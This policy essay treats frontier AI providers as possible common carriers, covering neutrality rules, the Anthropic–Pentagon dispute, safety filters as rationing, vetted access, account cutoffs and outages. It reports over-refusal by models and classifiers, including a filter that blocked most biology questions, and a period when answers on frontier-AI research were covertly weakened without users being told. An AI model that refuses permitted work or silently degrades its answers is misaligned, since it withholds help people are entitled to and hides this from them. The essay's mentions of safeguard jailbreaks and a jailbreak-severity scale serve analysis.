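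Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, call Anthropic's decision to reduce Windsurf's access to Claude a "kill switch." The term is too strong, because Windsurf kept running on other companies' models and its remaining Claude access. If one provider had supplied the whole market, Windsurf would have had no rival model such as Gemini to offer, and the firms reselling Claude might also have had to stop supplying it.

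### The neutrality proposal

The general rule in Ramzanali and Rajan's proposed law copies the wording of the Communications Act and forbids a model provider from discriminating unreasonably among "similarly situated" customers. The rule covers prices, access, speed, usage limits, reliability and which versions of a model a customer can get. It applies equally to customers that the provider owns or has invested in, so Anthropic could not give Claude Code faster service than a competing tool without a good reason.

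The draft also bans some specific practices. A provider may not:

- sell access to a model in a bundle with a product that the model doesn't need;
- favour its own affiliates when computing power is scarce;
- charge customers for switching to another model or using several at once;
- use confidential business information from a customer's application to compete with it;
- make access depend on a customer's accepting any of these practices.

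Providers would have to publish their prices and their policies for denying service and prioritizing customers' requests. They could still charge more for faster service. The duty would not require them to serve companies controlled by foreign adversaries or anyone on a government sanctions list, or to disobey a court order.

The draft still needs work. Its exception for fraud and security is in a list of things the law does not "require" providers to do, so read literally it excuses them from protecting against fraud, though it was evidently meant to let them refuse service to fraudsters. The draft also doesn't expressly require a provider to accept new customers, although its ban on undue preference might cover some refusals. It has no size threshold, so it would bind a small lab with many competitors as well as a monopolist. Its sponsors leave open which agency would enforce it.

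Ramzanali and Wheeler prefer an act of Congress to a regulation, and the history of net neutrality supports them. Net neutrality rules forbade internet providers to block or slow down lawful websites. The FCC adopted them again in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025, finding that Congress had not given the commission the authority. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act already forbids large platforms to favour their own products, but Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI.

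### When the customer is also a competitor

Ramzanali and Rajan think their rule would have stopped Anthropic from curtailing Windsurf's access. They are probably right, but the result depends on the meaning of "similarly situated," which the draft does not define. The natural comparison is with Cursor and other coding tools that continued to buy Claude for the same purpose. Anthropic could reply that Windsurf differed from them because OpenAI was about to acquire it.

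In the *Express Cases* (1886), parcel companies that had long rented space on passenger trains sued railways that wanted to carry parcels themselves or through a chosen partner. The Supreme Court held that a railway had to serve the public but did not have to carry other carriers.

The law later became more favorable to competitors. Forwarding agents combined small shipments from many customers to fill a wagon and paid the railway's lower full-wagon rate, which let them undercut the railway's own price for small shipments. Some railways refused them that rate. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to grant it, on the ground that a railway could not base its rates on who owned the goods. In 1976 the FCC similarly required AT&T to let customers buy its private lines in bulk and resell the service.

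On this later view, Windsurf would win unless OpenAI's ownership changed the service Windsurf was asking for. OpenAI's engineers might, for instance, have used Windsurf's access to train their models on Claude's answers, but Anthropic could have forbidden that by contract and ended the service if it happened. The capacity argument is also weak. Reserving computing power for customers who sign long contracts is reasonable if any customer can sign one, but Kaplan's remark suggests that a longer contract would not have helped Windsurf.

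Even so, the rule might not have helped Windsurf in time. The company had less than a week's notice and was offering Claude directly again about six weeks later, while a formal complaint to a regulator can easily take several months. To help a company in that position, the regulator would need the power to keep the service running during an investigation.

Equal prices also may not be enough to protect a competitor. Suppose a provider charges every coding company $60 a month per user for its model, which costs $20 to run. A coding company spends another $15 per user on its own staff and software, so it must charge at least $75 to break even. The provider also spends that extra $15 but sells its own coding tool for $70. On paper, its coding division pays the same $60 as everyone else and loses $5 per user. The provider as a whole still makes $35 per user, while an equally efficient competitor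 goes out of business.

Telephone regulators dealt with this problem, known as a price squeeze, by requiring a carrier's retail price to cover its wholesale price plus its other retail costs. Here the provider would have to charge at least $75. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft has no such test, and applying one would require separate accounts for the model and the applications.

### Objections to equal treatment

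A provider that is short of chips cannot give every customer full service, but it can still treat them equally. When mines wanted more coal wagons than were available, the Interstate Commerce Commission made the railways share out the wagons according to each mine's capacity. In 1910 the Supreme Court upheld the Commission's order to include in this allocation the wagons that carried the railways' own fuel. A regulator could likewise require an AI provider to include the computing power used by its own applications when it rations capacity. Research would be harder to include, because cutting it in every shortage would delay the next model.

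American antitrust law mostly lets a company choose its customers, since a firm that must supply its rivals has less reason to build anything they lack. This is a serious objection to imposing the neutrality rule on Anthropic in 2025, when Windsurf could buy models from several of Anthropic's competitors, but it is much weaker against a single provider. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that an electricity company had engaged in illegal monopolisation when it refused to sell wholesale power to towns that wanted to replace it with their own local systems. The towns had no good alternative.

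AI companies might also claim that a model's answers are their own speech, which the First Amendment protects. Courts have not settled this. In 2024 the Supreme Court said that social media companies engage in expression when they select and arrange users' posts. A year later a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, declined at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. But the neutrality rule would hardly affect what a model says. It would have required Anthropic to sell Windsurf the same Claude that it sold to others, at the same price and speed. The First Amendment objection would be much stronger against an order to train a model to say things the company rejects.

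Detecting unequal service may be the hardest problem in practice. A cutoff is obvious, but a customer whose requests go to the back of the queue sees only a delay. According to Ramzanali and Rajan, the Federal Trade Commission found that a large cloud company had given an AI developer it partnered with priority over a startup for access to leading chips. The startup itself could not have demanded the company's records.

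It is hard to detect when a provider gives one customer slightly worse answers, because a model's answers vary anyway. Suppose one customer's success rate on programming tasks falls from 90 to 87 percent while other customers' rates stay at 90. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, an inspector would need to run about 1,800 tasks through that customer's account and as many through another's. A regulator overseeing a single provider could afford this, but a small software company probably could not. The tests would work only if the provider could not recognise them.

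### The Pentagon as a customer

In 2026, a dispute over the terms on which Anthropic sold AI to the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, reached two courts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed the Department some uses that it denied to commercial customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Department used the model or block a prohibited use.

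In the autumn of 2025 the Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses." The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made surveillance possible on a scale that existing law was not written to address. The same court's earlier *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* summarised the Department's position as being that the Department, "not a private company," must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

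On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defence. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3.

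Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., because the Department had relied on two statutes. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and exceeded its authority under the first statute. The court also noted that the Department was free to choose another supplier. Thayer (2026), writing for a conservative policy institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology."

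The Washington appeals court accepted a similar concern when it upheld the designation on September 25, by two votes to one, under the second statute, a 2018 procurement law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the Department considered authorised. The California court had found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Department had installed it. That finding does not fully answer Katsas's concern, because a supplier could still build limits into the next model.

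On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems. In September, it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

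### What a duty to serve would have required

A rule against discrimination would not have helped the Department, because it wanted a freedom that Anthropic's commercial customers did not have either. Anthropic was willing to serve the Department on looser terms than those customers got, and had offered to help it move to another supplier.

A common carrier's terms must also be reasonable, and the Department would have had a better case on this point. An electricity company can't forbid an arms factory to use its power for making weapons. A commission might have treated Anthropic's two restrictions differently. Engineers could test the claim that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, as they could a railway's claim that a cargo was too heavy for its wagons. The restriction on surveillance rested partly on a judgment that the law had fallen behind the technology. Utilities usually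 can't withhold service to make up for gaps in the law, so a commission might well have struck out that restriction and left the question to Congress.

When several firms sell similar models, one of them can refuse a government's request without depriving the military of the technology. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other suppliers. With a single provider, the same refusal would amount to a veto over military policy. A duty to serve could override that refusal, but then no supplier would be able to refuse, which would trouble anyone who values a company's refusal as a check on the state.

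The duty to serve also protects only customers, and in this dispute the customer was the government, which used its power to punish the supplier. A single provider would need protection too, including notice and a hearing before the government acted against it. It would have less to fear from a boycott, because a government could not manage for long without the only supplier of advanced AI. But that dependence would also make a frustrated government more likely to do what Hegseth also threatened and compel the provider to supply the service.

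## Safety refusals and usage limits as rationing

A common carrier may refuse dangerous cargo, so even a strict duty to serve would still let a single AI provider decide which requests are too dangerous to answer. A railway could usually check by inspecting the cargo, but an AI provider has to guess, automatically and on a huge scale, what people will do with an answer.

### When a refusal becomes a prohibition

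Rationing means deciding who gets a service by a rule other than willingness to pay. Safety refusals fit this definition. A chemist whose question is refused is like a wartime driver without petrol coupons, because she would pay and the supplier has what she wants, but a rule prevents the sale. Safety refusals are an unusual form of rationing in that refusing the chemist doesn't leave more chemistry help for anyone else.

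If Claude refuses to answer a question about snake venom and ChatGPT answers it, the user loses little time, though Anthropic may lose a customer. If one firm supplies nearly all advanced AI, its refusals work much like laws that no legislature passed. The firm may also refuse to help with legal activities. A company can lawfully test its own network for weaknesses, yet Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that its generally available models "block most cyber work." Buying access through an intermediary may not get around a provider's limits. Ramzanali and Rajan cite press reports from January 2026 that Anthropic had curtailed a rival lab's use of Claude through the coding tool Cursor.

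The comparison with a law is a little too strong, because refused customers often still get some help. When a filter blocks a request to Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable model for general use, the system passes it to a weaker model. The weaker model is enough for most students, but it is less useful to a hospital's security team if its attackers have better tools.

A provider can ration by danger, by identity or by capacity, and each has a different remedy.

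| Basis | Who goes without | Example from 2026 | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Anyone whose request resembles a harmful one | Filters on biology and cybersecurity requests | More accurate filters |
| Identity | People who cannot prove that they are qualified | Special access for vetted security professionals | Faster and cheaper vetting |
| Capacity | People who have used up their allowance | Weekly usage limits | More computing power, or higher prices at busy times |

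A regulator would need to check whether a provider was restricting answers for safety or to save money. Under a price cap, a provider could use an overcautious filter to send more questions to a cheaper model and call this a safety measure.

### Why most refused requests are legitimate

Suppose customers send 1,000,000 requests in a sensitive field such as virology, and 100 of them are harmful. A filter that catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and blocks 2 percent of the rest would stop 95 harmful requests and 19,998 legitimate ones, or about 210 legitimate requests for each harmful one.

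The cause is the rarity of harmful requests. If a share b of all requests is harmful, and the filter catches a share t of those and wrongly blocks a share f of the others, the number of legitimate requests blocked for each harmful one stopped is

f(1 − b) ÷ (t × b)

Even if the filter wrongly blocked only one legitimate request in a thousand, it would block more than ten legitimate requests for each harmful one.

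A ratio of 210 to 1 may be worth accepting if one of the 95 requests could have led to an epidemic. To choose how strict to be, the provider has to compare settings. Say a looser setting catches 80 percent of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.2 percent of the others, so it stops 80 harmful requests and about 2,000 legitimate ones. The strict setting stops 15 more harmful requests but refuses about 18,000 more legitimate ones, or 1,200 for each. It is the better choice only if

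H > 1,200 × L

where H is the average damage prevented by stopping one harmful request and L is the average loss from refusing a legitimate one.

Suppose a strict refusal setting turns away 1,200 legitimate customers for each extra harmful request it stops. With several providers in the market, each of those customers loses $5 worth of time by asking another one. Many refused attackers also go elsewhere, so stopping one prevents only $10,000 of damage on average. The strict setting costs $6,000 for each extra harmful request stopped, so it is worth using. With only one provider, each refused customer loses the answer altogether, worth $100, while stopping an attacker prevents $100,000 of damage. The strict setting then costs $120,000 for each extra harmful request stopped, so a looser one is better.

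These amounts are invented, and the result depends on them. If the customer's loss rose only to $50, the strict setting would still be right. A monopoly therefore calls for looser filters only where the loss to legitimate users grows faster than the harm prevented. This seems more likely in cybersecurity, where refusing a defender may leave a weakness open to attack, than in virology, where even a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh many refusals.

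If the provider set its own refusal policy, it would probably be too strict, because it would be blamed for a disaster but would lose the customers it refused only if they could go elsewhere. For example, in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government put export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), much weaker models could find the same software flaws, and every model the company tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic still trained a new filter to block the technique, accepting that it would flag more harmless programming requests, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic had a reason to improve the filter because programmers annoyed by it could switch to OpenAI, but a single provider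 would face the same pressure from the government without that pressure from customers.

### How often the filters are wrong

*XSTest*, a 2023 test by Paul Röttger and colleagues, includes 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 percent of them outright. At that time, such mistaken refusals mostly came from the model itself. Labs now also use classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, so a question may be blocked even if the model would have answered it.

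Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. This safety margin makes them more likely to catch disguised harmful requests. The company gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any earlier model and at first blocked almost everything to do with biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed its release by weeks or months. Research on medicines can also look dangerous. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash.

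In June, an outside tester posting as seconds0 ran a small test that gave Fable 5 the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from a standard exam benchmark. The filter blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36 percent. It blocked all 15 in high-school biology and 11 of the 15 in virology, but none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered all 120. Fifteen questions per subject are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate for high-school biology could be as low as 78 percent. The test also used multiple-choice questions, which few customers ask. Still, the result matches Anthropic's own account of how broad the filter was.

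In August Anthropic rewrote the biology filter's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, the system switched to a weaker model about 85 percent less often on biology questions. If wrongful refusals in the virology example fell by that much and the filter still caught 95 harmful requests, there would be about 32 wrongful refusals for each harmful request caught, down from 210. A better filter can help legitimate users far more than a small change in strictness. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

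The clearest measurement of the effect of cybersecurity safeguards comes from two models released in September. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, so any difference in their scores is due to the safeguards or to chance. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower in Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards interfering with tasks unrelated to security. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false refusals than Fable 5 had at launch, though its filters were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

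### Access by identity

A provider can refuse fewer requests if it knows who is asking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a customer cannot get the looser safeguards by paying more.

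Vetting also eases the base-rate problem. If half of the million virology requests come from vetted researchers exempt from the filter, and all the harmful ones come from everybody else, the filter wrongly blocks about 10,000 requests instead of 20,000, and the ratio falls to 105 to 1. The gain shrinks if an attacker can pass the vetting or steal a researcher's account.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out how this works for security professionals:

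| Level | Who can apply | Permitted work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests | Two weeks, but longer in practice because of demand |
| Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | None |

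Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the highest level. Applicants for any level must prove their identity, and most have to let Anthropic keep records of their use. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

OpenAI has similar programmes. In September it limited access to the advanced cybersecurity features of its Astra model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, at first to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). It also offers a less restricted life sciences service to selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers."

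Honest and skilled people could lose access because they lack the right credentials. Anthropic accepts a security-testing firm for the Red Team level if it has a recognised accreditation, belongs to a leading professional body or has recently been credited with discovering a publicly listed flaw. A smaller firm without any of these must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. These conditions are sensible for one supplier among several. But if nobody could do competitive security work without the only advanced model, the same conditions would amount to a professional licence issued by a private company. American states also license doctors and electricians, but state boards act under a statute and their decisions can be challenged in court.

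Identity rules also fail badly when a provider cannot check identities. The June export controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone, including Americans, until July 1. It has also introduced identity checks for Claude users. In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, Forrester expects the checks to deter hackers and make users' activity easier to track, but sees Anthropic's privacy promises as a potential difficulty. If there were only one provider, its records could show what sensitive work every biologist and security tester in a country was doing.

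### Limits when capacity is short

AI companies ration computing power in the ordinary sense, because it is scarce. Anthropic rationed it by allowance and profession as well as by price. When Fable 5 returned in July, most paying subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly usage allowance on it for a week, and then had to buy credits. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 subscriptions for scientists, free at the standard level or $15 a month for five times the usage limit. With Fable 5.2, customers could pay double for answers up to two and a half times as fast.

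Price control would make such limits more common, as it did for natural gas in the United States. Federal price ceilings kept gas sold across state lines so cheap that by the early 1970s pipelines could not meet demand. The Federal Power Commission told pipelines to plan how to cut deliveries, and in 1973 it issued a list of nine priority classes. Homes and small businesses came first. Larger shops and offices came next, along with factories that used gas as a raw material or needed it to prevent damage to their equipment. Large industrial boilers that could burn another fuel came last.

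The list ranked customers by how much they needed gas and whether they had a substitute. A commission could rank AI customers the same way. Hospitals and emergency services might come first, businesses that need immediate answers next, and overnight jobs or work that a smaller model could handle last.

This approach also had weaknesses in the gas market. Pipeline companies allocated gas according to each customer's past use, which favoured established customers, and many utilities stopped connecting new homes. Households at the top of the list had little reason to save gas, even when schools and factories closed in the winter of 1976–77. In AI, a customer's needs can change within months, so past use would be a worse guide. A provider also can't easily tell which of a hospital's requests are urgent, and if urgent work went first, many customers would describe their work as urgent.

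In 1987 the economists Hung-po Chao and Robert Wilson proposed letting customers choose their priority from a menu of prices. Suppose 100 customers each want one job done at a busy hour, and the provider can do only 60. Forty customers would lose $10 each if they missed out, and the other 60 would lose $1 each. If the provider drops 40 customers at random, the expected total loss is $184. If it charges $1 for guaranteed service, the 40 with urgent work will pay. The rest will take their chances, since a two-thirds risk of losing $1 is an expected loss of only 67 cents. The total loss falls to $40.

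The provider could then give each customer 40 cents from the $40 it collects. Urgent customers would pay a net 60 cents instead of facing an expected loss of $4. The others' expected net loss would fall from 40 cents to 27. Everyone gains, and nobody has to prove anything to the provider. Chao and Wilson also found that a few priority classes capture most of the benefit.

What people will pay for priority depends partly on their wealth, so a hedge fund can outbid a free clinic whose need is greater. A commission might therefore reserve some capacity for essential services and sell priority in the rest. It would also have to protect the ordinary service, because a single provider that sold priority could profit by making the ordinary queue slower than necessary. The French engineer Jules Dupuit observed a similar practice in the nineteenth century, when railways left third-class carriages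 without roofs to frighten passengers into buying second-class tickets.

### What utilities must do before cutting someone off

Closing an account is much more serious than refusing one request, and resembles disconnecting a home from its utilities. Willie and Mary Craft of Memphis bought a house that had been two flats, and the city utility kept sending them two sets of bills. It cut off their service five times while they tried to find out why. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the Supreme Court held that before disconnecting customers, the utility had to tell them how to dispute a bill and let them meet an employee with the power to correct mistakes.

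The Crafts could rely on the Constitution because the city owned the utility. Four years earlier, in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co.*, the Court had rejected a similar claim against a private electricity company, even though the state regulated it closely and the company had a partial monopoly. A private AI provider's customers would probably have no constitutional right to a hearing either, so a statute or a commission would have to require one.

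State rules commonly require private utilities to give customers written notice several days before a disconnection, along with a way to dispute it. Many states forbid or delay disconnection in very cold weather, or when a doctor certifies that it would endanger someone's health. A utility can still act at once to stop a gas leak.

AI customers have much weaker protection. Forrester notes that Anthropic has an appeals process for people who believe it disabled their accounts by mistake. But in the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. A utility-style rule would let a single provider suspend an account immediately to stop an ongoing attack, with a prompt hearing afterwards. In other cases, the provider would have to give notice first. A hospital or water company could keep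 its access during the dispute, perhaps under closer monitoring, much as a medical certificate keeps a sick person's electricity connected.

### What an accountable refusal policy would need

The provider should publish what it refuses and what evidence would lead it to lift a refusal. Anthropic's programme for security professionals already does much of this, with lists of permitted work, prohibited activities and acceptable proof. If there were only one provider, these lists would determine what a whole country could do with advanced AI, so a public body should have to approve them after hearing from the people affected.

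Customers also need to know when a refusal has happened. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it chose not to tell users when the model was limiting its help with developing frontier AI. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that safeguards would make the model's answers less effective in these cases, for example by altering the user's instructions, rather than switch to a weaker model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. It soon reversed the decision and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff."

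The limits affected only 0.03 percent of traffic, but that is 300,000 of every billion requests. A researcher who gets a deliberately poor answer may abandon a good idea, and she can't appeal a refusal she doesn't know about. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in these limits, since its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. A single provider with the same rule could use its model to stop anyone from building a competing one. If the provider made its refusals visible, a commission could ask whether each limit protected the public or the provider's monopoly.

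The appeals system would have to handle both individual refusals and whole categories of refusals. In the virology example, if one in twenty wrongly refused customers appealed, the provider would face 1,000 appeals for every million requests, which would take about 170 hours to review at ten minutes each. Letting hospitals, universities or trade associations challenge a whole category would be more efficient, since one successful case could fix thousands of mistakes. Individual appeals would still matter for people with unusual work or urgent needs.

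An outside auditor should measure both false refusals and missed harmful requests, because a provider punished only for the misses would refuse more requests. False refusals are fairly easy to count. If the auditor read 1,000 of the 20,093 blocked requests, about 995 would turn out to be legitimate. Missed harmful requests are much harder to find, because there are only five among the nearly 980,000 requests that the filter let through. The auditor would have to send its own disguised harmful requests. With about 500 of them, it could measure a catch rate near 95 percent to within two percentage points.

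Some misses are more serious than others. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale for jailbreaks, the techniques people use to get around a model's safeguards. It rates each technique by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how hard it is to find. A commission could adapt the scale for its audits, but jailbreaks of a single provider's model would usually score worse on the first factor. Anthropic could show that Amazon's discovery added little because other companies' models could do the same things. A single provider could make that comparison only with its own older models, open-weight models and conventional tools.

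### Whether published rules would help abusers

Providers can object that an attacker who knows the rules will word requests to avoid them. The objection is strongest against giving detailed reasons for refusals. If every refusal named the phrase that triggered it, an attacker could change one phrase at a time until the request passed the filter.

But a rule can be public while the method of detecting violations stays secret. Americans can read the tax code, but the Internal Revenue Service doesn't disclose the formula it uses to choose returns for audit. An AI provider could likewise announce that it will not help the general public make viruses more contagious, and keep the workings of its classifier private. Attackers already know that labs block such requests, so publishing the rule would mainly inform legitimate users, who would otherwise have to guess whether to reword a question, apply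 for vetted access or give up.

The provider could also tell anonymous users only the category of a refusal and how to appeal, while giving vetted laboratories a fuller explanation. Limits on repeated attempts would slow down anyone probing the filter.

Some rules would have to stay secret for a time, such as those that would reveal a new attack that the provider could not yet block. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program often give its maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. A provider could likewise file a secret rule with the commission, with a date for publication. A customer refused under that rule could appeal to officials who knew the rule and could overturn it.

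## Outages when everyone depends on one provider

Customers can also lose an AI service because it breaks down. Engineers measure this risk by availability, the share of time that a service works. A provider with 99.5 percent availability is down for 43.8 hours a year. If one firm supplied nearly all advanced AI, nearly everyone would lose it during the same hours. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's research, warns that a market with one or two providers could leave society "vulnerable to errors and attacks in a single point of failure."

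### How much a second provider helps

If a customer can switch instantly between two providers that are each down 0.5 percent of the time, and their outages are unrelated, both will be down at once 0.005 × 0.005 of the time, or about 13 minutes a year.

In practice the two may rent space in the same data centre or rely on the same network company. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault brings down several supposedly independent systems. If each provider is down for a share u of the time, and a fraction β of that downtime comes from shared causes, both are down for

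βu + ((1 − β)u)²

of the time. With u at 0.005 and β at 0.1, that is about 4.6 hours a year. Shared causes account for all but 11 minutes of it, so a third provider with the same weakness would save at most 11 minutes. Once a country has two or three providers, it gains more from removing what they share than from adding another.

Having several providers also helps customers who never switch, because fewer of them lose service at once. A hospital whose systems are down can send urgent cases to one whose systems work. Suppose the damage in any hour rises with the square of the share of customers affected, and an hour with everyone cut off causes one unit of damage. A single provider that is down for 43.8 hours a year causes 43.8 units. If two providers with unrelated outages each serve half the customers, one or the other is down for about 87 hours a year, but each of those hours causes a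 quarter of a unit. The total is about 22 units, although each customer still loses 43.8 hours.

### What it takes to switch

Few customers can switch to another provider instantly. A company may have spent months adjusting its prompts (the written instructions it gives a model), which can work worse on another model. Its software may depend on the model using tools in a particular way. Its documents and past conversations may be stored with the provider that has failed. A hospital that has tested one model on referral letters doesn't know how well another would read them.

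Some of these problems have technical solutions. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) tested 750 switches between AI providers. Simple switching kept the service running but lost the conversation nearly every time. Their own system, which forwards the conversation to the new provider, preserved it in 99.2 percent of cases. They also found that programs must wait for increasing, partly random intervals before retrying a failed request, because repeated requests can otherwise overwhelm the backup provider too.

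Spare capacity is harder to arrange. If one of two equal providers fails when both normally use 80 percent of their computers, the other has room for only a quarter of the failed provider's customers. With five equal providers, each 80 percent busy, the remaining four have just enough room for all of them. AI companies already limit use because computing power is scarce, so many would have little room for a competitor's customers.

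Software developers seem to have trouble switching even now, when many models are on sale. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compared AI disruptions with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records when someone releases a trading program. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, about a third fewer accounts than usual released a new trading program (95 percent confidence interval, 8 to 51 percent). Releases were again down by a third two days later and then recovered. Over four days the loss was about 15 percent. Wu could not see which AI services the developers used or whether they tried another.

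Trading programs that were already running carried on as usual, because they do not wait for an answer from an AI model before each trade. Wu also cites a study of customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace when it went down. The damage from an outage therefore depends on whether people use AI to prepare their work or need it at every step. More companies are now handing whole tasks to AI agents, which cannot work while the model is down.

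### How often AI services fail

Anthropic (2026) publishes the availability of each of its services over the previous 90 days on its public status page. The figures improved over the summer of 2026.

| Service | 90 days to June 10 | 90 days to August 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude website and app | 98.82% | 99.36% |
| Claude API, used by other companies' software | 99.17% | 99.46% |
| Claude Code | 99.02% | 99.38% |
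| Claude for Government | 99.92% | 100% |

At the June rate, the website would be down for about 103 hours a year, and at the August rate for about 56. These figures probably understate the trouble customers had. Anthropic's status page runs on software that normally counts a partial outage at less than its full length and leaves out periods when the service is only slow. The company also decides what to report. On August 14, a faulty security certificate made the status page hard to reach for about three hours.

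Wu's registry of AI outages covers 17 companies that make models. From January 2025 to October 2026, it lists 709 disruptions that affected developers and lasted between one hour and a day. Anthropic had 303 of them, totaling 838 hours, and OpenAI had 175, totaling 887 hours. Each of these two companies therefore had some kind of disruption for 5 to 6 percent of the period. That is several times the downtime on Anthropic's status page, because many disruptions affected only one model or a small share of requests. The counts are a poor guide to which company is more reliable, because a company that openly reports small faults will have more entries.

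The causes of outages are mostly unknown to outsiders, because 95 percent of the companies' reports gave none. Among the disruptions with a stated cause, 27 percent came from a cloud supplier, 20 percent from a change the company made to its own systems and 19 percent from too much demand. Researchers with access to internal records have found similar patterns. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which covers Microsoft's services, identifies infrastructure as the main cause. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model settings, the software that runs the model and day-to-day operations.

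### September 3, 2026

On the morning of September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed for many users. Outages at any one of them are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) noted that it was unusual for all three to go down together. *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok down for several users globally* (Kapoor, 2026) reported more than 43,000 complaints about ChatGPT on Downdetector, a site that tracks outages, and some about Google's Gemini.

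The companies gave three different explanations for the outages, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI said a routing error began at about 7:43 a.m. Pacific time and that it had a fix in place by 8:17, though more errors followed. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, which ended at 9:16. Parts of Grok were down for about three and a half hours. Its developer, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, said its computing centre in Memphis had failed and apologised to its "impacted compute partners."

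Anthropic may have been one of those partners. In June, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month to use Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, so the same failure could have stopped both Grok and part of Claude. But Anthropic did not name a site, and SpaceXAI did not name its partners. A routing error at OpenAI sounds unrelated. Users leaving one broken service might also have overloaded the others, but none of the companies said this had happened.

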